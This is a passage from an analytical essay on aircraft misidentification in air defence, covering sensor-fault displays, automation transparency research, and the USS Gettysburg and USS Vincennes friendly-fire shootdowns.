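Even splitting best described civilians' judgements. Among Canadian Navy officers, half split the cues evenly and half counted them only in the total. Two officers on the same crew could therefore differ by 15 points in their judgements of the same ten readings.

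A cue that is inconclusive because its sensor is broken should not change the odds that an aircraft is hostile. Both habits reduce confidence in whichever identification the other cues favor. With six peaceful cues and one hostile, the same officers would become less sure that the aircraft was peaceful, so officers on a ship with several broken sensors might trust their own returning aircraft less. This is an extrapolation, because the participants saw inconclusive values, not blank fields.

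### Sensor status beside the label

The most direct remedy for a hidden fault is to show, next to the label, whether the sensors behind it are working. How much this helps depends on how faults are detected. In the earlier example, one aircraft in ten is hostile, and a working interrogator gets no reply from 5% of friends and 99% of hostiles. Suppose the interrogator has a 5% chance of having failed, and a built-in test catches 80% of failures with no false alarms.

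| What the operator sees | Chance that the interrogator has failed | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| No status display | 5% | 53% |
| "Working" | 1% | 65% |
| "Failed" | 100% | 10% |

Operators can read the status at a glance. The danger is that the test may miss a fault. The operator then sees a reassuring message and has more reason to believe that the silent aircraft is hostile than they would without the status display.

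Replies from real aircraft are a useful second check, since any valid reply shows that the interrogator was working at that moment. A display could show the time since the last valid reply from anyone. A crew could also challenge two aircraft that it already knows are friendly. With a working interrogator, both would stay silent only 0.25% of the time, so two silences would raise a 1% suspicion of a fault to 80%. (The calculation fails if both aircraft carry the same wrong code.)

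The US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting display. If one of the ship's weapons went off-line, the list of available weapons would show this automatically. The description mentions no similar indication for the identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogator.

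### "No data" and "unknown"

"Unknown" is a conclusion about an aircraft, while "no data" describes a sensor. An aircraft can be unknown because its cues conflict or because hardly any have arrived. The operator should check which source is wrong in the first case and seek another report in the second.

An empty IFF field may mean that nobody has challenged the aircraft, that the interrogator is down, or that a working interrogator sent a challenge and got no answer. Only the unanswered challenge is evidence about the aircraft. A separate symbol for each case would address missing reports, and hidden faults once somebody has detected them, but not omitted cues.

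Extra symbols take up space and attention. Officers who tried the TADMUS prototype found its text-heavy panels harder to use than its graphic ones, so a short code or a change in shading may work better than a sentence.

### The age of each report

A symbol on a map can look current even when the report behind it is old. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 60 kilometres in four minutes, so a position reported four minutes ago may be badly wrong.

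Feher, Callan and colleagues (1990), in *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions*, ran four experiments in which US naval officers defended two aircraft carriers against a simulated bomber raid. Each experiment had between 12 and 32 officers, whose main decision was when to launch interceptors. In two experiments, the researchers cut the data link and voice radio for a third, a half or two-thirds of the time. The officers then launched significantly later during the first 30 minutes. Most concentrated on one map display however old its contents were, neglected other sources and tended to disregard contradictory information. Most didn't realise how much the interruptions had hurt their results, so they did little to compensate.

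Neither a second message channel with delays of three to five minutes nor false reports about where the main raid was significantly affected performance. The officers may have paid these sources little attention.

In the fourth experiment, officers facing a simple raid with full communications had launched 83% of their interceptors by the 60th minute. When the raid was more complex and communications broke down, they had launched 67% or 62%, depending on which link the researchers interrupted. Feher and colleagues concluded that complexity makes the loss of information worse. These three figures can't show that, because the raid and the communications changed together.

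The TADMUS display showed how old each alert was instead of when it occurred, because officers wanted the age and otherwise had to work it out. It also showed past data in grey. Marking old data in these ways addresses missing reports and can reveal a hidden fault, because the positions from a link that has stopped sending grow steadily older. The researchers did not measure the effect of the age display separately.

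The display should treat the age of a position and the age of an identity separately. Evidence of an aircraft's origin is still good after an hour if radar has tracked the aircraft without a break. If the track has since crossed another, even two-minute-old evidence may be worthless, so the display should mark crossings too. Programs can also join a new track to one that the radar lost, which Farrell calls stitching, and give the new track the old one's origin and suspected intent. A display could mark such an identity as inherited, so that the operator knows it depends on both tracks belonging to the same aircraft.

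### Evidence for and against

One panel in the TADMUS display listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, what remained unknown, and the assumptions required to accept the assessment. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft carried weapons to treat it as a threat. An officer who saw this assumption listed could send a friendly aircraft to look. The panel directly addresses missing reports, but it helps with omitted cues only if the operator notices that the list leaves out a fact they know.

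Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the whole display with eight experienced teams, each led by a ship's commanding officer and the tactical action officer who directs its defence. Every team ran two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with the display and two without it. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle stages and took more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats. By the late stage, teams without the display had identified about as many critical contacts. Teams were no more likely to warn aircraft or aim radar at them with the display than without it.

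The teams also exchanged less sensor data by voice and had less need to clarify IFF responses and radar emissions. The drop in spoken sensor data was barely statistically significant (t = 2.16, p < .05). The published degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers treated 16 pairs of runs as independent, although only eight teams took part.

These results are encouraging for the whole display but only weak evidence for the panel itself. The researchers lacked the resources to test each part separately, and they did not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams attacked by mistake. The officers rated the panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but they looked mostly at other parts of the screen. They found the panel most helpful when they had time to read it and the data conflicted.

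Liebhaber and Feher later proposed a faster version. Each cue has a bar on one side if it raises the threat rating and on the other if it lowers it, with the raw value in between. The display lists all the cues the program uses, and no others, from most to least important. An operator who has just heard a radio call about a damaged aircraft could see at once that the program does not use radio calls. However, a cue without a bar could have a neutral value or no value at all, unless the designers mark the difference. The proposal drew on interviews and earlier research, and Liebhaber and Feher said it still needed a usability study.

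### Programs that advise without knowing everything

Experiments with software agents that give advice come closer to the problem of the omitted cue. In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions, the first plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The researchers varied the agent's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about its advice.

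Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased. Their workload and response times did not rise, whereas in earlier research greater transparency had improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. The result suggests that people can use an explanation to spot what an adviser has left out. But participants met such an error in more than a third of missions, so they had much more reason to look for one than a crew whose system is nearly always right.

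Many later experiments use three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, operators see the program's goal and proposed action. The next level adds its reasoning, and the highest adds the expected outcome and the uncertainty about it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reviews the findings. More transparency usually helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Some researchers found no benefit, and in some cases people did worse because the explanation made them more inclined to agree. In most experiments, people took no longer to decide.

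Fuller displays typically improve accuracy modestly. For *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), researchers at the University of Western Australia based their sample size on the effect in their own earlier studies, d = 0.43. The average improvement in accuracy was therefore 0.43 times the standard deviation of individual improvements. If those improvements follow a bell curve, about two people in three do better with the fuller display. The 73 participants in the new experiment were students who had to pick the better of two unmanned vehicles and could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

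Extra information may not improve an operator's decisions unless the system also gives a recommendation to compare it with. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues expected extra information to help most when the program gave no recommendation, but it improved decisions only when the program gave one. People seemed to study the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Withholding the recommendation to make operators think harder could therefore lead to worse decisions. Participants who got a high level of information decided faster and reported less workload than those who got a medium level.

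Designers can also explain the system before the shift begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified task of steering ships clear of collisions. Participants whose instructions listed what the decision aid took into account followed its advice more often and did better. Explaining the system beforehand adds no work during an engagement. But following the advice more often helps only when the advice is better than the operator's own judgement. An air-defence operator who knows something about an aircraft that the system doesn't take into account has to rely on the system less for that aircraft, and a higher average rate of compliance doesn't show whether operators can do this.

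### Showing how much the system doesn't know

A program can also display its uncertainty. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants worked with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, and some also saw how confident it was. Explaining how the adviser had reached its recommendation made people better at deciding when to follow it, but showing its confidence did not.

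Other results are mixed. Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that adding uncertainty to a display did not further increase operators' trust. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) separately evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. Usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, but performance rose. The trust result isn't a failure, because uncertainty displays aren't meant to increase trust. The drop in usability matters more, since a busy crew may ignore an awkward display.

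Confidence scores may help so little because they come without reasons. An operator who reads "70%" can't tell whether that number accounts for a fact they know. Belief models can calculate an explicit share of ignorance, which would give the operator somewhat more information. It would distinguish an aircraft with strong conflicting evidence from one with almost no evidence, even though a single probability might be 50% for both. The share would help mainly when reports are missing, because a hidden fault doesn't increase it.

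Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they disliked precise figures because a number made a threat rating look more exact than it was, and that "high", "medium" and "low" were enough. These words are quick to read, but "medium" still doesn't show whether the evidence is conflicting or lacking. Another option is Farrell's method, which reports only as specific an identity as the evidence supports. The screen might then show "fighter" without naming a type, and the operator would know that the type remains to be found out.

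### Checks outside the screen

Some checks bring in evidence that the machine never had. The most general requires the crew to have a second independent source before it fires. This can help with all three gaps, provided that the sources don't fail together. Suppose a friendly aircraft fails to answer IFF 5% of the time and its own position report over Link 16 fails to arrive 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both signals will be missing for one friendly aircraft in 400. But if damage to the aircraft's electrical system causes a fifth of the IFF failures and always disables the data link too, both will be missing for 1.2% of friendly aircraft, or about one in 83.

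The rule also lets some attackers through. If the second source is a radar signature that correctly identifies 80% of hostile aircraft, a crew that requires it will hold fire on the other 20% until another source confirms that they are hostile.

A voice challenge is quicker to arrange. The operator calls the aircraft by radio, which bypasses the transponder and the interrogator, so the call can make up for a missing report or a hidden IFF fault. The pilot may also mention something missing from the data, such as damage that forced a change of route. But silence is again weak evidence, because the pilot may be on another frequency or have a broken radio.

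The call must also reach the right aircraft. In the tests that preceded the TADMUS display, officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and attributed completed actions to the wrong track. An operator who challenges one aircraft but records the lack of reply under another creates false evidence about the second. The prototype kept no record of warnings and replies, and team members asked one another about them as often with the display as without it. Morrison and colleagues proposed adding such a record.

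Visual identification by a friendly pilot gives information that no sensor on the ship can match at long range. It can help when reports are missing or faults are hidden, and the pilot may notice things the algorithm has no field for. It requires a friendly aircraft nearby and enough time. If a patrolling fighter is 30 kilometres from the unknown aircraft and each flies towards the other at 250 metres a second, they meet after one minute. A fighter that has yet to take off will take far longer, and may itself need to be identified as friendly.

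Return corridors take little time during an engagement because planners set them up beforehand. They give a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder another way to show its identity. Suppose 90% of friends and 10% of hostiles fly inside the corridor. If a silent aircraft had a 69% chance of being hostile before its position was considered, that chance falls to 20% inside the corridor and rises to 95% outside it. The 95% is too high for a damaged aircraft, because the same damage can silence the transponder and force the pilot off the route. The corridor therefore protects most friends but increases the risk to the few in the worst trouble, unless someone passes on a warning that they are coming.

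One crew may notice a sensor fault that the next crew does not, as happened aboard USS Gettysburg. At handover, the outgoing operator could name each degraded sensor and explain what a missing signal from it now means. The incoming operator could repeat this back and test the system by challenging a known friendly aircraft. If the outgoing operator said only that "IFF is degraded", the new crew would have to work out that a missing reply no longer counts against an aircraft. This handover takes a few minutes per shift, but it does not address faults that nobody has discovered.

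Crews can also practise with degraded sensors, but repetition alone may teach them little. The officers in Feher and colleagues' experiments completed three to five simulated raids in half a day, and they still launched late after several runs with similar outcomes. Those experiments were not training courses. In a course, instructors could pause after each run to show the crew which reports had stopped, when, and what other source was still available.

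### When there is no time to check

The main objection to all these remedies is that a missile may arrive before the crew can complete them. A ship's radar might first detect a low-flying missile at about 27 kilometres, as it comes over the horizon. The missile would arrive in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 30 seconds at 900. That is too little time to send a pilot to look, and a missile cannot answer a voice challenge. Delay can also be a problem with aircraft. The officers in Feher and colleagues' study tended to wait until they could see the threat on radar, which left some interceptors too little time to reach the bombers.

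Crews can do much of the work before any attack by testing the interrogator, telling the next crew about faults and learning the air corridors. When a friendly jet is returning from 150 kilometres away at 250 metres a second, they have ten minutes to identify it if someone starts as soon as the track appears.

Early checks also help a crew decide whether a late one is worth the risk. Suppose the ship is in danger, so that missing an attacker is ten times as bad as firing on a friend. Suppose also that a final check would recognise 90% of friends and never mistake an attacker for one. If a silent aircraft has a 69% chance of being hostile, the crew should make the check only if the delay has less than about a 4% chance of letting an attacker through. If the crew knows the interrogator is broken, the aircraft has only a 10% chance of being hostile, and the check is worth making unless the risk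 from delay exceeds about 80%.

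## Unreported sensor failures in the USS Gettysburg shootdown

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed close behind the second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times.

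A year later, the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation, overseen by a rear admiral who commanded a different carrier strike group. The findings quoted in the press describe a hidden fault combined with missing reports. The crew also lacked other information that might have made up for both.

### The hours before the shots

The carrier Truman and its escorts, which made up the strike group, had entered the Red Sea about a week before the shootdown to fight the Houthis, whose forces in Yemen were attacking ships. Gettysburg did not join them until 18 December. According to Baird Maritime's *Captain of US Navy ship involved in "friendly fire" shootdown relinquishes command*, the cruiser's captain was also the group's air and missile defence commander, so his duties covered threats to the whole group.

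All times are GMT, three hours behind Yemen. At about 5 p.m. on 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

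Commanders then ordered the defending aircraft back to the carrier. One was a Super Hornet fitted as a tanker, which had recently refuelled the jet behind it. As the aircraft returned, a new team took over in Gettysburg's combat information center, the room where the crew tracks and identifies contacts.

The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The tanker's crew saw the first one rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. The second crew switched on their afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. They estimated that the missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths, consistent with the 100 feet given in other accounts.

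### Four degraded sources

Gettysburg had four main technical means of recognising the jets, and all four were in poor condition that night or had been shortly before.

The first of these failures was in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigators list several intermittent faults. Old IFF returns stayed on the display, returns in the newer Mode 5 did not appear, and some returns did not match the tracks on a network that ships and aircraft use to pool their radar data.

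Faults like these are harder to notice than a dead interrogator. A reply can reach the ship, and the equipment can pass its own test, while the software fails to attach the reply to the right track. A display showing the time since the last valid reply would look normal. To find such a fault, the crew would have to challenge an aircraft they already knew to be friendly and check that its track changed to "friend". Even this test might miss an intermittent fault.

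The jets' own reports over Link 16 should have supplied a second identification. If the times Air Force Times gives are all in GMT, as they appear to be, the three-hour outage can't fully explain why they didn't, because the link had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired. The investigators also found that the link had worked poorly for weeks, and they listed a problem with these self-reports among the cruiser's deficiencies.

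*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO commentary written before the investigation came out, repeated a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16. The published findings make that explanation less likely because they place the problem on the ship.

The other two sources were radars. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Had it been working fully, either radar might have tracked the jets back from their patrol areas. When an aircraft first appears on radar close to the carrier, there is no earlier track to show where it came from. The published findings don't establish that the two Super Hornets first appeared this way, but the gap in coverage makes it likely.

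Several sources protect an aircraft much less when all of them are unreliable. If IFF and Link 16 each fail independently for a third of friendly aircraft, one in nine lacks both, compared with one in 400 at the 5% failure rates used earlier.

### Who knew about the faults

The watch team on duty did not know that IFF had failed, although several of the ship's watchstanders, the sailors who work at the consoles, told investigators about frequent IFF problems. Business Insider reported that, early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg exchange tracks and identities with other units. According to Air Force Times, the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed.

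The faults were not properly reported up the chain of command, and the new watch team was not told about them. The investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Even without a warning at the handover, a crew that knows its IFF fails every few days has reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence. The team may not have made that connection, or the people who had seen the earlier failures may not have been on duty.

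Senior officers knew about the separate problems but did not consider them together. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have made people more likely to ask questions.

The investigators, as quoted by TWZ, include the deficient IFF among the circumstances of the decision. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) appears to contradict them by stating that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, though the same article describes the IFF malfunction and the Hawkeye's radar trouble. The confusion may come from the Navy's short public summary, which mentions only people and training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's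 *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and stepping in when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

### From "unknown" to "cruise missile"

The jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", which accurately described what the ship's sensors had established. The crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. If the ship's Aegis system assigned the label automatically, it left a doubtful case to people, as a referral arrangement requires.

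Real cruise missiles had attacked the group that evening, and there was some confusion over whether the attack had ended. A jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ship, as a missile aimed at it would. The resemblance is otherwise poor, because the jet slows down to land and by the final approach is much slower than a typical anti-ship cruise missile. Before the investigation, TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the mistake puzzling because a refuelling flight is predictable and undemanding, and because Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service.

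The most damaging mistake may have been that observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone who believes this will think a new contact near the carrier is almost certainly not a friendly aircraft, whatever the sensors show.

This belief also limits how much a warning about the IFF fault could have helped. In the earlier example, when a working interrogator received no reply, the odds that the aircraft was hostile rose by a factor of 19.8. The table applies that figure to two crews with different beliefs about the traffic around them.

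| What the crew believes before challenging the aircraft | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile, if the crew thinks IFF works | Same chance, if the crew knows IFF has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten contacts are friendly | 69% | 10% |
| One in ten contacts is friendly | 99% | 90% |

The first crew would change its mind about the aircraft if it learned that IFF had failed, but the second would still be 90% sure that the aircraft was hostile. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Gettysburg's crew needed a correct count of returning aircraft at least as much as it needed to know that the IFF system was down. If the system had been working, though, a valid reply could have shown the crew that its count was wrong.

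### Information that could have corrected the mistake

Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times. The following table shows what else could have helped and what went wrong, based mainly on reports by TWZ, Air Force Times and The Aviationist.

| Information | Who had it | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the aircraft's return | Those who planned the strike | Gettysburg took no part in the planning, and its watch team did not understand the timing or the return plan |
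| Which aircraft were still flying | The carrier, which was landing them | Some messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser thought that everyone was back |
| Friendly tracks on another display | The strike group's lawyer | The lawyer noticed them at 11:25 p.m., the minute in which the shooting began |
| Radio contact | The aircrews | The carrier and the cruiser gave them conflicting information |

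The return plan could have served as an extra cue, but it did not reach the cruiser, for reasons that had little to do with sensors. The air defence briefing went out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and not every unit received it. The commander responsible for approving the plan was also the captain of Gettysburg, whose crew misunderstood it.

The friendly tracks are the clearest evidence that the correct identity existed somewhere in the strike group. The lawyer saw "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. A program that compared labels across the group could have raised an alarm when two displays showed different identities for the same object. But if the friendly label appeared only when the lawyer noticed it, the alarm would have come too late for the first jet.

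Voice radio is the usual fallback when IFF fails. Forces News explained before the investigation that a jet's crew could radio the carrier about the failure, and the carrier would then tell the escorts to change their rules for firing. This works when the aircrew knows about the failure. Here the fault was on the ship, and the crews had no reason to think they had gone unrecognised, so only the cruiser could have initiated radio contact in time. Business Insider reported that a Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there was no warning before the shot.

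The strike group's lack of practice working together made these problems worse. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of tanker ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. One official told investigators that the group never had a chance to discover that something didn't work and try another way. Crews who had practised landing many aircraft during an attack might have known how returning jets normally appear on the cruiser's screens, and whom to call when one looked wrong.

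### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

After the first missile, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through the strike group. But for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not order anyone to cancel the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Both accounts can be true if people other than the captain made those calls.

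Most of the delay came after both missiles had left the ship. The launches were less than two minutes apart, so an order after three minutes would have helped the second jet no more than one after five. The remaining minutes still mattered for the third Super Hornet, which the cruiser was tracking as a target. In US air-defence terms, "hold fire" also means stopping missiles already in flight from reaching their target where technically possible, so a very fast order might have helped the second jet too.

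The investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the magazine that superior officers must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. The admiral would have had less than two minutes to learn of the mistake, believe the report and contact the cruiser. A staff that has practised this can do it, but only if somebody reports a doubt immediately, without waiting for proof.

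Misidentifications also tend to recur, because a sensor fault, or a false belief that everyone has landed, affects every returning aircraft alike. Once the crew had reason to think that one "cruise missile" was a Super Hornet, they also had reason to doubt the identification of the other contacts approaching the carrier. Pausing fire immediately would have been risky if real missiles were still coming, but less risky than a minute earlier.

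### Was the decision wrong?

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given "the totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness" (a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship) and that his team was unable to help him regain situational awareness.

These findings are consistent only if "available" includes facts that had not reached him. A captain who thinks that all his aircraft are back and that IFF is working can't allow for an aircraft still in the air or a fault in IFF. The investigators held that he could have known, because he had the ability to understand and reduce both the equipment problems and the crew's lack of proficiency. On this view, much of his failure came in the days before the shot. That is a fair standard for a captain, particularly one who directs air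 defence for a whole strike group, but it is too harsh as a judgement on the decision itself, given what he seems to have believed at the time.

The verdict depends heavily on another finding, that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Suppose that letting a cruise missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet. If the captain had to fire immediately or not at all, firing would be the better choice whenever the chance of a missile exceeded one in eleven (9%). Even someone who knew about the IFF fault might have put the chance higher than that. But if there was time to ask the carrier which aircraft were still flying, it was wrong to fire before asking.

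It is harder to establish how much time the captain thought he had. A crew that mistakes a contact for a cruise missile will also think it has only seconds left, so the check that would correct the mistake can seem too dangerous. The finding about time also applies to the whole strike group, because people who were not deciding whether to fire could have raised the alarm while the jets were still on their way back.

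Hindsight could have made the evidence look clearer than it was, because the investigators already knew that the jets were friendly when they gathered the facts pointing that way. A better test would be to find all the contacts that had looked like the jets on Gettysburg's screens and count how many were hostile. The strike group had destroyed four attackers that night. The crew's mistake was easier to make than it now seems if some of those attackers had looked much like the jets. But if they had been much faster, or had come from a different direction, the crew overlooked a cue that did not depend on IFF or Link 16.

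Fatigue and stress are also partial explanations. The investigators thought physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch team to understand the situation. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* reports that the group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones. Tired people can miss a message or fail to question a colleague, and a captain with a poor grasp of events then loses the help they most need.

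### Repairs and retraining

The IFF problem extended beyond Gettysburg. A Navy official told reporters that the way IFF exchanged data with other systems was faulty "across the board". Another said more than $55 million had been spent on correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. When the investigation came out in December 2025, the Navy said it was on a path to clearing the backlog of software faults.

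More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. If many of them had the same faulty software and only one shot down an American jet, the fault alone does not explain the shootdown, which supports the investigators' emphasis on training and communication. But the comparison is rough, because few of those ships were probably protecting a carrier while it recovered aircraft under attack, and an intermittent fault may not have appeared on the others when it mattered.

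The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for developing surface and mine warfare. The number of initiatives does not show whether crews now recognise a failing IFF system sooner. A more useful measure would be how often and how quickly crews notice faults that instructors introduce without warning during exercises.

The captain left his post in January 2025, which the Washington Times described as the end of a standard two-year tour. The newspaper added that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy dismissed him for cause. Officials declined to publish the penalties for anyone involved. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said the penalties could range from requalifying for watch duty to proceedings under military law. Penalties might make crews more careful,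 but fear of them could also discourage sailors from reporting that they have misread a display or missed a fault.

### Other recent incidents

The Red Sea campaign had already produced one near miss between allies in February 2024, when a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. The missiles never reached the drone because the warship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

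Less is known about the three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, apparently by a Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this when he wrote, and the military was still investigating.

If that account is correct, the Kuwaiti case resembles Gettysburg's: in both, the shooter expected an air attack, and one mistake about identity led to shots at several aircraft. A fighter pilot has fewer people nearby to question a decision than a cruiser's captain does. But there is no public evidence that an IFF or data-link fault played any part in Kuwait, so it is too early to count the incident as another hidden sensor failure.

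An American F-16 went down near Iran on 4 December 2026. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026), published the next day, reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down. Both aircraft belonged to US forces, so differences between national IFF or data-link systems are an unlikely explanation. It was not yet known whether the second pilot received no identification, received a wrong one or never checked.

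## Time pressure and operator error in the USS Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's sensors were working and its computer held correct data on the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, but the crew misread or misreported both. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery's computer labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the label and shot the jet down. The official inquiries into both shootdowns are much more detailed than the redacted findings on USS Gettysburg.

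### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American investigation. The US Department of Defense released his report, with comments by two of his superiors, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The report compares the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings of tracks and button presses.

On the morning of the shootdown, the cruiser USS Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had fired on the cruiser's helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there eight days earlier, and American commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Local orders told ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy",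 so the Airbus had this label almost from the start.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 | 900 | The ship's radar detects the airliner |
| 6:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports an IFF code that Iranian F-14s use |
| 6:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away |
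| 6:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 6:53:45 | 15 | Over 11,000 | Soon after this, a crew member reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54:05 | About 12 | Over 12,000 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 6:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 6:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The captain had much less than seven minutes to decide whether to fire. Fogarty found that he made the decision about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put the real time available for the decision at under a minute. For most of that time the captain was directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the cruiser's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

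The captain of the Vincennes had rearranged his team for the Persian Gulf. His best air-defence officer sat beside him as an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence. The adviser also had to report both the surface and air battles to headquarters by radio, so he had less time to check the data. In the last minute and a half, the coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" before selecting a weapon.

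### A code from the wrong aircraft

The misidentification of the Airbus as an F-14 seems to have started with an IFF reading. Military and civilian aircraft both reply in Mode III, but airliners have no Mode II. The Airbus sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, but one operator saw the Mode II code 1100 on a separate IFF unit and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. When the operator selected the Airbus at take-off, the unit began accepting replies from the area around the airport. The operator had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. At 300 knots, an aircraft flies 7.5 nautical miles in that time. The weather was also trapping radio signals near the sea surface and carrying them unusually far, so a reply from the runway could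 have reached the ship.

The ship's main computer, which matched each IFF reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the Airbus. But another crew member labeled the track "F-14" on the large shared screen. The officers around the captain could then see the label, but not that it was based on one brief reading.

A code is weaker evidence of an aircraft's identity if it may have come from a different aircraft. Suppose a military code mistakenly appears beside 5% of airliners. Even if every F-14 sent that code, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1 / 0.05 = 20, meaning the code would be at most 20 times as likely to appear beside an F-14 as beside an airliner. An operator who assumes that codes always belong to the selected aircraft puts no limit on this ratio, so a single reading can outweigh all the other evidence.

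Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the mistake was not critical. Without the code, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the report convinced the air-defence team that the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew's behaviour supports him. The crew began addressing the aircraft as an Iranian fighter on the military distress frequency. When one officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 tag remained.

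### A climb reported as a descent

The Airbus climbed steadily until the missile hit it, but in the half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported over an internal voice circuit that the plane was losing altitude.

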